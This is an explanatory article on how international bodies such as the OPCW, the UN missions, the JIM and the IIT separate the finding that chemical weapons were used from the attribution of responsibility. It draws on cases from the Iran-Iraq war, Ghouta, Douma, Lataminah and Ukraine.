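# Separating the finding that a weapons violation occurred from the naming of those responsible

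## The separate decisions between a suspected violation and a penalty

Bodies that oversee arms control treaties often consider whether someone used a prohibited weapon separately from who used it. In March 2018 a nerve agent injured three people in Salisbury, England, and the British government asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check its identification of the poison. Independent laboratories confirmed the British result. The OPCW's team had no mandate to name a culprit, and its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) notes the agent's high purity but does not identify where it came from or who used it.

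A suspected attack can lead to a penalty in six steps. First, someone alleges that an attack took place. Investigators then decide whether anyone used a prohibited weapon (a finding of use), and they identify the substance and, if they can, its origin. The next step is attribution, a factual finding about which person, unit, group or state carried out the attack. A treaty's governing bodies may then decide that a state has broken the treaty (a finding of non-compliance), and a penalty may follow. The process can stop after any step, and different bodies are usually responsible for different steps.

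### The treaty and its organs

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only their use in war. Under the CWC, whether a toxic chemical is a weapon depends on its purpose, so chlorine that is lawful for treating water becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. A finding that a chemical weapon was used therefore requires evidence of what someone did with the chemical, as well as a laboratory result.

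The OPCW implements the CWC. Its Technical Secretariat, made up of staff and inspectors led by a Director-General, may not take instructions from any government. Member states make decisions in two bodies. The 41-member Executive Council oversees compliance from day to day, and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat, is the highest authority. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, while the Conference must first seek consensus on such matters and may vote only after a cooling-off period. Commentators on the treaty attribute this difference to the Council's role in handling suspected violations, where seeking consensus could let a few states block a prompt decision.

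Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors turn the legal question of compliance into technical questions with reproducible answers, and the policy-making organs use those answers to judge compliance. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked in the Secretariat for 13 years, describes this design in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). The treaty is less clear about who finally declares a violation. Some negotiators insisted that each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. The rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's sites, support that reading because they require the Council to review the inspectors' report and address any concern about non-compliance.

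### Who takes each decision, and on what evidence

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | A state | Place, time and apparent effects of an attack |
| Finding of use | International inspectors or experts whom the UN appoints | Samples, remains of munitions, medical examinations, interviews |
| Substance and origin | Laboratories, reporting to the inspectors | Chemical structure, impurities, markings on munitions |
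| Attribution | A team with a specific mandate, or national police and intelligence services | Flight records, chains of command, testimony, access to the weapon |
| Finding of non-compliance | The policy-making organs; individual states for their own purposes | The facts above, and a legal link between the attacker and a state |
| Penalty | The Conference, the UN Security Council or states acting alone; criminal courts for individuals | A political decision with enough votes, or proof of personal guilt |

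A state can allege a chemical attack without accusing anyone. *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, Part XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets out the formal procedure. A state that requests an investigation should give, as far as it can, the state on whose territory the alleged attack took place, the location, the time, the type of weapon and its effects. The list does not include the suspected user. Inspectors then have a right of access to affected areas, hospitals and refugee camps, and may take samples and interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. They must deliver a final report within 30 days of their return.

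Part XI also requires inspectors to report any information they collect, such as impurities found in a sample, that might help identify a weapon's origin. The origin alone does not establish who used the weapon. Tracing an agent to one factory would narrow the list of people who could have obtained it, but thieves or buyers might have used it without the factory owner's knowledge.

As of May 2024, no state had invoked the Part XI procedure, according to *The alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* by Ahmet Üzümcü (2024), the OPCW's former Director-General. Members have preferred less formal routes: technical assistance visits, in which the OPCW takes and analyses samples at a member's request, and special OPCW missions to Syria.

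The OPCW has standing authority to attribute chemical attacks only in Syria, where its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) names users of chemical weapons. Anywhere else, the policy-making organs would have to decide case by case whether to set up a comparable team, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). A state may also investigate an attack itself and ask the Secretariat for expert help. Even in Syria, according to Trapp, the team establishes only the facts about the perpetrators, and the Council and the Conference decide on responsibility and on what to do next.

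Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the penalties. If a member ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a problem, the Conference can restrict or suspend that member's rights under the treaty. It can recommend collective measures where a prohibited act may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and it must bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Because suspension applies to a specific state, a finding that chemical weapons were used is not enough unless the state responsible is named. The OPCW cannot order the use of force. The UN Charter leaves that to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

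### When an act counts as the act of a state

Whether a state is legally responsible for a chemical release is a separate question from who released it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed the international rules on state responsibility in 2001. The acts of a state's organs, including its armed forces, police, intelligence services and ministries, count as the state's conduct when done in an official capacity, even if an officer exceeds orders. The acts of private persons count in narrower circumstances, chiefly when those persons act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

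Judges have disagreed about how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, found that the United States had financed, armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' breaches of the laws of war, because the evidence did not establish that the United States had effective control over the operations in which the breaches occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. A government can therefore supply an armed group without being legally responsible for a particular attack by it.

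A state that did not carry out a chemical attack may still have broken the CWC. Trapp imagines a citizen who joins an insurgency abroad and uses a chemical weapon there. The citizen's state may have failed to make such acts a crime, or failed to extend its law to citizens outside its borders. The treaty does not rank these failures by severity, although the state's responsibility would plainly be heavier if it had ordered the attack.

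Individual guilt is a separate question from state responsibility. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists the use of poison gas among war crimes, and a prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed or contributed to the crime with the required intent and knowledge. Proof that a country's air force dropped the bomb is enough to establish state responsibility, even if nobody learns which crew was flying. A court can also convict someone of an attack for which no state was responsible.

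### How sure investigators must be

Most international fact-finding bodies, including the IIT, ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something happened. The UN usually defines this as having a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe it happened. The International Criminal Court applies a similar threshold when it issues an arrest warrant, but its judges require "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A team could therefore properly attribute an attack to a military unit on evidence too weak to convict any of its members.

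Investigators use the same phrase when the evidence falls short. Since 2014, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) has determined whether toxic chemicals were used as weapons in Syria, but it may not name those responsible. It examined an October 2017 incident in Al-Yarmouk that the Syrian government had reported. The OPCW summarised the result as "no reasonable grounds" for concluding that anyone had used chemicals as a weapon. The evidence did not reach the threshold, but this does not prove that no chemical weapon was used.

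Neither Part XI of the verification annex nor any general rule for special missions sets a standard of proof. Trapp quotes a warning that he and three colleagues published in 2018 that improvised missions are flexible, but governments can contest their conclusions because nobody has agreed on a standard beforehand.

### The inquiries of the Iran-Iraq war

The practice of separating whether chemical weapons were used from who used them is older than the CWC. In November 1983, three years into its war with Iraq, Iran told the United Nations that Iraqi forces were using chemical weapons. No treaty body existed to investigate. The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists to Iran in March 1984. Their terms of reference appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984). He asked them to determine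 whether chemical weapons had been used in Iran and, if so, their type and the extent of their use, but not who had used them.

The specialists took liquid from an unexploded bomb near the front, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified it as mustard gas. A second liquid, which Iranian officials linked to an attack on 17 March, was the nerve agent tabun. The specialists also recorded that Iranian Revolutionary Guards described three Iraqi aircraft and that the bomb fuses carried instructions in Spanish, but they drew no conclusion from either. They concluded unanimously that the areas they inspected had been attacked with chemical bombs and named the two agents, but did not say who had used them. In the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1984), dated 30 March, the members of the UN Security Council condemned the use that the mission had reported, also without naming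 a user.

A year later one of the four, the Spanish military doctor Manuel Dominguez, examined Iranian patients in European hospitals. He found that mustard gas had injured Iranian soldiers. According to the news summary *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*, he concluded from most patients' statements that aircraft had dropped it. His finding did not identify the attacker.

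In 1986 Pérez de Cuéllar also asked the mission to examine the circumstances of use, but he still did not ask who had used the weapons, and the team again worked only in Iran. The United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986) describes two kinds of evidence that the specialists had lacked in 1984. Nine wounded Iraqi prisoners gave consistent accounts, and nearly all said that bombs from Iraqi aircraft had injured them. They identified the aircraft as Iraqi because the aircraft were bombing Iranian positions and drawing Iranian anti-aircraft fire. A captured Iraqi pilot said that he had flown two "special missions" with chemical bombs.

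All of these men spoke in Iranian custody, which is a reason for caution. The specialists judged that the men had spoken freely, and the pilot's account had some independent support because he correctly described the colour, shape, markings and weight of the bombs that the team had examined in 1984. Fragments from craters near Abadan also matched those bombs, and the team detected mustard gas there. The specialists did not visit the battle zone around Fao and had only medical examinations and testimony as evidence for it.

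The specialists concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces on many occasions. This attributed the use to an organ of a state and required no finding about the guilt of any individual, not even the pilot. The specialists also made a legal judgement when they described the continuing chemical warfare in their covering letter as a breach of the Geneva Protocol. Pérez de Cuéllar wrote the same when he sent their report to the Security Council. On 21 March the Council's members repeated the conclusion about Iraqi forces and condemned a "clear violation of the Geneva Protocol of 1925" in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986).

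The Security Council's response did not reflect the finding that Iraq was responsible. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2002) recalls that, although another UN team named Iraqi forces in 1987, the Council's resolution 612 of May 1988 called on "both sides" to refrain from future use of chemical weapons. Iran blamed political expediency, and also complained that the Secretary-General had sent a single medical specialist to Iran after the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. A doctor could establish that chemical weapons had injured the patients, but Iran argued that the mission could not identify the attacker without munitions experts.

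The early inquiries therefore separated whether a weapon was used from who used it, because of what the Secretary-General asked and what evidence the specialists could reach. The 1986 team named Iraqi forces under terms almost as narrow as those of 1984, so investigators did not always need an explicit request to name the user. The limit was firmer by 2013, when an attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, was investigated under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, the standing procedure that grew out of these missions. The experts confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, but as Üzümcü notes, they had no mandate to identify the perpetrators.

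## How inspectors establish that a chemical weapon was used

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, weeks after the attack at Ghouta, and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents for destruction. By the following spring, people in opposition-held towns were reporting attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical. On 29 April 2014 Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, announced a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether the reports were true.

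No member state had requested a formal investigation under Part XI. According to the OPCW, Üzümcü relied instead on his general authority to uphold the treaty's purpose, and the Syrian government accepted the mission. The two sides settled its terms of reference, including the bar on assigning responsibility, in an exchange of letters in May 2014. The government accused in most of the allegations therefore had a say in what the investigators could ask. The arrangement also let inspectors enter a country at war without waiting for member states to vote.

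The team could not reach every site, even with the Syrian government's consent. On 27 May 2014 a bomb and gunfire stopped its convoy as it drove towards the opposition-held town of Kafr Zeita. In several later investigations the team met witnesses in neighbouring countries instead.

The FFM can take up an allegation from almost any source, including the Syrian government. The Al-Yarmouk case began in November 2017, when the government reported that Islamic State had used toxic chemicals against a rival armed group, Aknaf Beit al-Maqdis. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's news report *OPCW*, some of the rival group's fighters had reportedly lost consciousness or had trouble breathing. The government had named an attacker, but the FFM considered only whether the attack had involved chemicals.

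It is unclear whether a Director-General could set up a similar mission elsewhere. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* (2024), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the Director-General could do so for Ukraine on the same general authority. But Fernando Arias, Üzümcü's successor, told member states in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative in response to allegations from Sudan's civil war. Syria's acceptance of the 2014 mission may explain part of the difference.

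### Interviews, samples and the chain of custody

FFM investigators visit the site of an alleged attack if they can. They collect hospital records and interview victims, witnesses, first responders and treating doctors, as the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes. Witnesses can say when an attack happened, what they heard and smelled, and where people collapsed. Doctors can describe symptoms that narrow down the type of chemical. Sarin and other nerve agents typically constrict the pupils and cause convulsions, while chlorine burns the eyes and airways. Investigators compare these accounts with one another and with recorded admission times.

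Some chemicals leave much better evidence than others. Sarin breaks down in soil into a compound that has almost no other source, and it binds to proteins in the blood, where a laboratory can detect it weeks later. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, and the chloride it leaves behind is also present in ordinary salt, so investigators look for less common compounds that form when chlorine reacts with wood or other materials. Findings about chlorine therefore tend to depend more on testimony and the remains of the container.

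Investigators must also be able to show that nobody tampered with a sample. They do this through a chain of custody, a record of who held the sample from collection to analysis. When inspectors collect a sample themselves, they seal it, label it and record each transfer. If someone else collected it, the record may begin only when inspectors receive it, and they need other evidence that the sample came from the place the supplier named.

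The FFM faced this problem after sarin killed scores of people in the opposition-held town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators judged the town too dangerous to visit. They attended autopsies of victims in Turkey and watched medical staff take samples from casualties, which gave them a secure chain of custody for that evidence. They had none for the soil and other environmental samples, which came from people working in opposition territory and, separately, from the Syrian government. Russia criticised the investigation for relying on samples that inspectors had not collected. But laboratories found traces of sarin in material from both sides, which makes it much harder to argue that one side planted the evidence.

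### How the designated laboratories work

The OPCW sends samples to designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that have qualified through regular proficiency tests. In these tests, staff receive samples with unknown contents and must identify any relevant chemicals by more than one analytical technique. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that was not in the test sample. Laboratories must keep passing these tests to remain designated.

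The Secretariat divides each sample from a real investigation and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, which analyse them independently. It also includes control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, to check whether a laboratory is producing false results. Two matching results make a laboratory error unlikely, but they cannot rule out that someone contaminated the sample before inspectors sealed it, so the chain of custody matters even when the chemical analysis is certain.

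### From a chemical to a finding of use

To conclude from a positive sample that a chemical weapon was used, the FFM needs evidence of how the chemical reached the site and whom it harmed. It also has to consider other explanations, such as an industrial leak. The strength of the evidence varies, and so does the wording of the FFM's conclusions.

| Incident | Chemical | FFM's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
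| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Use as a chemical weapon, without qualification |
| Lataminah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | "Very likely" used |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | "Likely" used |
| Douma, April 2018 | Probably chlorine | Reasonable grounds to conclude that use took place |
| Aleppo, November 2018 | None established | Evidence did not show whether use took place |
| Al-Yarmouk, October 2017 | None established | No reasonable grounds to conclude that use took place |

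The FFM did not attach percentages to these phrases, so readers cannot tell exactly how much surer it was about Lataminah than about Saraqib. The distinction makes little difference to the next stage because, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the Investigation and Identification Team can take up any case in which the FFM has determined "use or likely use".

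By October 2025 the FFM had deployed 72 times and issued 22 reports covering 76 allegations. It had identified 20 incidents of confirmed or likely use: 14 with chlorine, three with sarin and three with sulfur mustard. One allegation can cover several incidents, so 20 in 76 is not a confirmation rate. The FFM's next report, for instance, will cover five allegations containing 16 incidents in total.

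The total of 20 is also a poor estimate of how many chemical attacks took place in Syria. Independent analysts have counted as many as 336, according to *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame*, an analysis from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Their count may include incidents that would not meet the FFM's threshold. The FFM, for its part, has examined only some of the reported attacks and could not reach a conclusion on others.

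The work continues under Syria's new government, which replaced that of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Inspectors visited an alleged attack site near Aleppo in December 2025 and took samples. They had planned interviews and further visits for late February to April 2026 but postponed them to June because of unrest in the region, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

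### Confirming a chemical in Ukraine without deciding on its use

In Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed that CS, a tear gas, was present but did not decide whether anyone had used it as a weapon. At Ukraine's request, it reported on three technical assistance visits between November 2024 and June 2025. Ukrainian investigators had collected grenade and soil samples along the front line. After each visit, two designated laboratories working separately found CS. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS for riot control but prohibits its use as a method of warfare.

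Arias explained the limits of these results in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Ukraine had asked for help identifying chemicals found on the battlefield. It had not asked the OPCW to establish the facts of their use or to help identify the perpetrators. Arias said such investigations would need a different legal framework. The visiting teams did confirm that the Ukrainian investigators had maintained the chain of custody.

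A finding of use seems to require little evidence beyond these results. A tear gas grenade on a front line is hard to explain as law enforcement, and RUSI considers the samples strong evidence that CS was used as a method of warfare. But for a formal finding, someone would still have to establish that the gas came from a grenade that a soldier had thrown or dropped at a known time and place, and not from a leaking or abandoned one.

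The samples are much weaker evidence of who was responsible. CS is widely available, and each side in the war accuses the other of using chemical weapons. Arias also said that states holding riot control agents do not have to accept regular inspections of them. Inspectors therefore have no verified record of national holdings to compare a grenade with. The grenade's markings, or testimony from soldiers who saw it arrive, could provide a better lead.

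Others have nevertheless treated the results as a finding against Russia. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) that the OPCW had concluded that Russia used its own stockpiles against Ukraine. None of the three visits produced that conclusion. Russia may well have used CS, but the OPCW had confirmed only the chemical, and the claim also credits it with finding that the chemical was used and that Russia was responsible.

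Ukraine could also seek a finding of use by asking for emergency assistance under the treaty's Article X, which covers riot control agents used in war. That request would lead to an OPCW investigation. Another option is a Part XI investigation. RUSI reads Part XI as allowing inspectors to supervise sampling remotely, so they might not have to reach the front line. In March 2018, inspectors in The Hague watched by satellite as people collected samples at a former chemical weapons store in Libya. RUSI expects Russia would strongly oppose using the same method in Ukraine.

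### Evidence of use that also points to a user

Inspectors in a Part XI investigation must report what they learn about a weapon's origin, so they may have to disclose evidence about who used it. They do not have to search for such evidence or say whom it incriminates. Suppose impurities in a nerve agent matched one country's production method. The inspectors would have to report the impurities, and any government with the right reference samples could match them to that method.

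The 2018 decision that created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) uses similar language for a more ambitious purpose, instructing the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting all information that may be relevant to the origin of the weapons. The treaty therefore requires ordinary investigators to pass on some of the evidence that the IIT uses to name a culprit. Inspectors in a Part XI investigation separate use from attribution by not concluding who was responsible, but they must still report the facts that bear on that conclusion.

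The FFM works under its own terms rather than Part XI, but its evidence also overlaps with the IIT's. In late 2025 the Secretariat asked Syria, under the fact-finding mandate, for logs, daily reports and flight records from military locations. A flight record could help establish use by supporting a witness who heard a helicopter before the gas spread, and it could also show which unit flew the helicopter. Since June 2025 a single Office of Special Missions has coordinated both kinds of investigation in Syria.

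Inspectors can sometimes avoid implying who was responsible through careful wording. In its conclusion on Saraqib, the FFM wrote that chlorine had escaped from cylinders "through mechanical impact", without stating what the cylinders had fallen from. Readers could easily infer the answer, since witnesses had described a helicopter.

### Rocket types and bearings at Ghouta

The UN team that investigated the Ghouta attack of 21 August 2013 published measurements that others used to look for the culprit, though the team did not name one itself. The attack was the deadliest use of chemical weapons in the Syrian war. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026), a monitoring group, has recorded 1,144 people killed and about 5,935 injured. Many had gone into basements to escape shelling, and the sarin collected there because it is heavier than air.

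The team, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. The inspectors interviewed survivors and medical staff, took blood, urine and soil samples, and examined the remains of rockets. In September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets carrying sarin had struck the area.

The report described two types of rocket, a 140-millimetre artillery rocket of Soviet design and an unusual 330-millimetre rocket with a large container for liquid. At a few impact points, the team also estimated the direction a rocket had come from, for example by lining up a hole in a screen or wall with the place where the rocket had stopped, and gave it as a compass bearing. All this was worth recording as evidence of use because it showed how the sarin had arrived. The team warned that other people had handled some of the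 fragments before the team reached them.

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, drew two of the bearings on a map. The lines crossed at a Syrian Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres from the impact points, and the organisation treated this as strong evidence against the government. In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist, calculated that the 330-millimetre rocket could fly only about two kilometres. If they were right, that rocket could not have come from the base. Sellström had already called a similar figure for its range a fair guess.

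This did not clear the government. Eliot Higgins, who investigated the war through online videos, argued that government forces held positions within the shorter range, and he had collected footage of them with rockets of the same design. The episode shows that a bearing alone does not identify who fired a rocket. Human Rights Watch also needed an estimate of the range and an assumption that both rockets came from the same place, and the UN team had endorsed neither. Because the team did not say who was responsible, this reasoning was left to people who had not visited the site.

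In May 2026, inspectors checking Syria's old weapons declaration found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to a UN News report carried in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The discovery supports the view that the Assad government possessed these rockets, but it cannot show who fired them on a particular night. At the Security Council, the Russian delegate objected that the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame for the find too quickly. The inspectors' mandate for that visit did not cover any attack.

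### The cylinders at Douma

In the Douma case, the findings on use and on responsibility both depended largely on how two gas cylinders had reached the places where they were found. On 7 April 2018, 43 people died in Douma, an opposition-held town near Damascus that government forces were about to capture. Witnesses described breathing difficulties, burning eyes, coughing and vomiting. One yellow cylinder lay over a hole in a rooftop terrace, above rooms where many of the victims had died. The other, also yellow, lay on a bed beneath a damaged roof in a separate building.

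The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites on 14 April, before inspectors had reached Douma. According to the Arms Control Association, Russian and Syrian forces kept the inspectors out for a week, and an advance party came under fire on 18 April. The inspectors entered on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. By then, someone had moved a cylinder, and a metal frame and tail fins visible in early photographs were gone. The FFM did not say who had interfered with the site. Syria also asked the inspectors to examine a warehouse where it said rebels had made chemical weapons, but the inspectors concluded that the rebels had made explosives there.

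The FFM published its final report in March 2019. The laboratories had found no nerve agents, but had found chlorinated compounds that indicated contact with a reactive form of chlorine. The FFM concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, and that it "was likely molecular chlorine" (quoted in Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*). The FFM had no samples from the dead and no autopsy records, and acknowledged that it could not link the victims' symptoms to one specific chemical.

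To decide whether the cylinders had released the gas, the FFM had to explain how they had reached the buildings. It asked outside engineers to analyse the damage, and they found that one falling cylinder could have broken the terrace and the other could have passed through the roof and come to rest on the bed. The FFM did not mention an aircraft in its conclusions, but the frame, the fins, the dented nose of one cylinder and the broken concrete all suggested a drop from the air.

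An air drop pointed to the government because no rebel group in Syria had aircraft. It did not by itself identify the government, since Russian aircraft were also flying over Syria in support of Assad, but it excluded the rebels, whom Syria and Russia accused of staging the scene. If somebody had instead carried the cylinders into the buildings, much of the evidence for a chemical attack would have been lost and the rebels would have been the main suspects. Even if the FFM named nobody, any judgment about how the cylinders had arrived would make one account of responsibility much more likely than the other.

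### The dispute over the Douma report

In May 2019 a group of academics critical of Western policy on Syria published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an engineer and longtime OPCW inspector. Henderson thought it more likely that people had placed both cylinders by hand than that aircraft had dropped them. He argued that the hole in the terrace looked more like the result of an explosive munition, and that the condition of the cylinders did not match the damage around them. The FFM had considered an explosion at the terrace and thought it less likely because the typical pattern of fragments was missing.

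A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had objected earlier, in an internal email of June 2018 that WikiLeaks later published. He complained that colleagues had rewritten a draft report in a misleading way. Whelan argued that the laboratories had found chlorinated compounds only at very low levels, and that these could have come from sources other than chlorine gas, such as household bleach. He also thought the symptoms did not fit chlorine. Victims had foamed heavily at the mouth and seemed to have collapsed close together, whereas people exposed to chlorine usually have time to try to escape.

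Whelan's supporters emphasize a 2018 meeting at which the OPCW consulted German toxicologists. According to TRANSCEND's *Highly Protected*, an article sympathetic to him, the toxicologists doubted that chlorine had caused the deaths and raised the possibility of a staged attack. The article also says that the OPCW admitted, during a legal dispute with Whelan, that it had concealed the consultation and the advice. If this is accurate, the final report left out an expert opinion that readers needed to judge it. That would be a serious failure of disclosure, though it would not establish that the toxicologists were right.

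Defending the final report in May 2019, Arias said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards possible attribution, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that the OPCW had therefore directed him to submit it to the IIT. This is a weak reason for leaving it out. Whether a cylinder fell or somebody carried it was central to the finding of use. The FFM had included the outside engineers' work on the same question, and an analysis that supported an air drop had as much bearing on responsibility as one that opposed it.

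Arias's other reasons were stronger. After an inquiry into the leaks, he said in February 2020 that Henderson had not been a member of the FFM and had written his assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. Whelan had left the organisation in 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. The three outside engineering studies used different methods and reached compatible results. Henderson and Whelan disputed how Arias described their roles, and Henderson presented his case at an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020.

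The IIT then examined Douma again, with authority to name those responsible. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the elite Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders on a residential area and killed 43 named people. It concluded that the rooftop cylinder had ruptured on impact and quickly filled the building with chlorine at very high concentrations. Chlorine at such levels can disable people before they get away, which offers an answer to Whelan's point about the victims' sudden collapse. The IIT also investigated the theory that rebels had staged the attack and found no solid evidence for it.

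The 2023 finding is the better-supported account. The IIT had more time than the FFM, tested the rival explanation directly and combined engineering with evidence about the gas, the victims and the helicopters. Some dissenters rejected the finding simply because the IIT is part of the OPCW, whose conduct they were challenging. Nobody can now settle the engineering argument by re-examining the cylinders. In 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed both, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

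## How an international team identifies the user

The IIT could examine Douma only because the FFM had already made a finding of use there. The IIT also cannot investigate any incident already attributed by the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), an earlier body run by the OPCW and the UN. If the FFM cannot reach a conclusion, as in Aleppo in November 2018, the IIT is not allowed to look for a culprit, even if one side is strongly suspected.

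According to its first report (OPCW, 2020), the IIT counted 39 incidents of use or likely use when it began work in June 2019. That is more than the 20 in the OPCW's later totals, probably because the IIT counted each attack in a cluster separately. The IIT removed the six that the JIM had attributed, which left 33. The team was too small to investigate them all, so it ranked them by casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the type of chemical, and drew up a provisional list of nine. It has since published findings on six of the nine. The other three attacks date from April 2014.

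After the handover, the IIT can still conclude that an attack was staged. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, rebels who released a toxic chemical to incriminate the government would have used a chemical weapon, so the IIT could name them as the perpetrators.

### The JIM's findings

The UN Security Council created the JIM in August 2015 to identify the "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators started from the FFM's evidence, interviewed more witnesses, hired forensic institutes and compared several explanations for each incident. They graded the evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and did not name a user if it fell below sufficient. In 2016 the JIM examined nine incidents and reached a conclusion on four.

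In three of those four cases, the JIM found that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine. In the fourth, at Marea in August 2015, it concluded that Islamic State had used sulfur mustard, mainly because it judged that no other party had the means and motive to do so there. In October 2017 it attributed a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh to Islamic State and the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian government.

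The Khan Shaykhun investigation introduced a method that the IIT later developed. Laboratories compared traces of the sarin with a key ingredient from Syria's surrendered stockpile, and the JIM concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with it. The JIM also disclosed that hospital records appeared to show 57 patients admitted before the attack. It did not investigate these records further and could not say whether they reflected staging or poor record-keeping in a crisis, but judged that the discrepancies did not undermine its conclusion.

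The JIM's mandate ended in November 2017, and the UN later gave the IIT access to its archives. Together the two bodies have named the user in 13 attacks.

| Attack | Chemical | Named by | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | JIM | Syrian government |
| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | JIM | Syrian government |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | JIM | Syrian government |
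| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | JIM | Islamic State |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | IIT, fourth report (2024) | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh, 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | JIM | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | IIT, fifth report (2026) | Syrian government |
| Lataminah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | IIT, first report (2020) | Syrian government |
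| Lataminah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | IIT, first report (2020) | Syrian government |
| Lataminah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | IIT, first report (2020) | Syrian government |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin | JIM | Syrian government |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | IIT, second report (2021) | Syrian government |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | IIT, third report (2023) | Syrian government |

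At Saraqib, the IIT found that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine, and that the gas had affected 12 people whom the IIT could name. At Marea, it found that Islamic State units had fired sulfur mustard from artillery while trying to capture the town, and that 11 named people had suffered symptoms. The Marea finding shows that the IIT does not always blame the government, but it is a modest test of impartiality because no member state was defending Islamic State.

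### Tracing the sarin at Lataminah

Lataminah, which the OPCW also spells Ltamenah, was a rebel-held town north-west of Hama. Sarin injured at least 16 people there on 24 March 2017 and at least 60 on 30 March. The IIT could not enter Syria, and it decided not to treat the government's refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt. It worked from the FFM's material, 20 interviews of its own, videos, satellite images, flight observations and pieces of metal that local people had collected.

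The IIT examined six pieces of metal from the crater of 24 March and found two that might have come from a chemical weapon. It set one aside because it could not fully confirm the chain of custody. Investigators used videos and interviews to trace the handling of the other, a heavy cone-shaped fragment, from the crater to the FFM. A specialised institute then compared the fragment's shape with drawings of Syrian chemical bombs and concluded that it was probably part of an M4000, a type that Syria had designed and built.

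The attack of 30 March left better evidence. The remains included part of the device that mixed the bomb's ingredients and two filling plugs that were still closed. Technicians opened the plugs with difficulty and found chemicals associated with sarin inside, where nobody could easily have added them afterwards. The bomb's fuze had also worked normally on impact. Munitions specialists said that setting off an empty bomb on the ground with a separate charge would have caused different damage.

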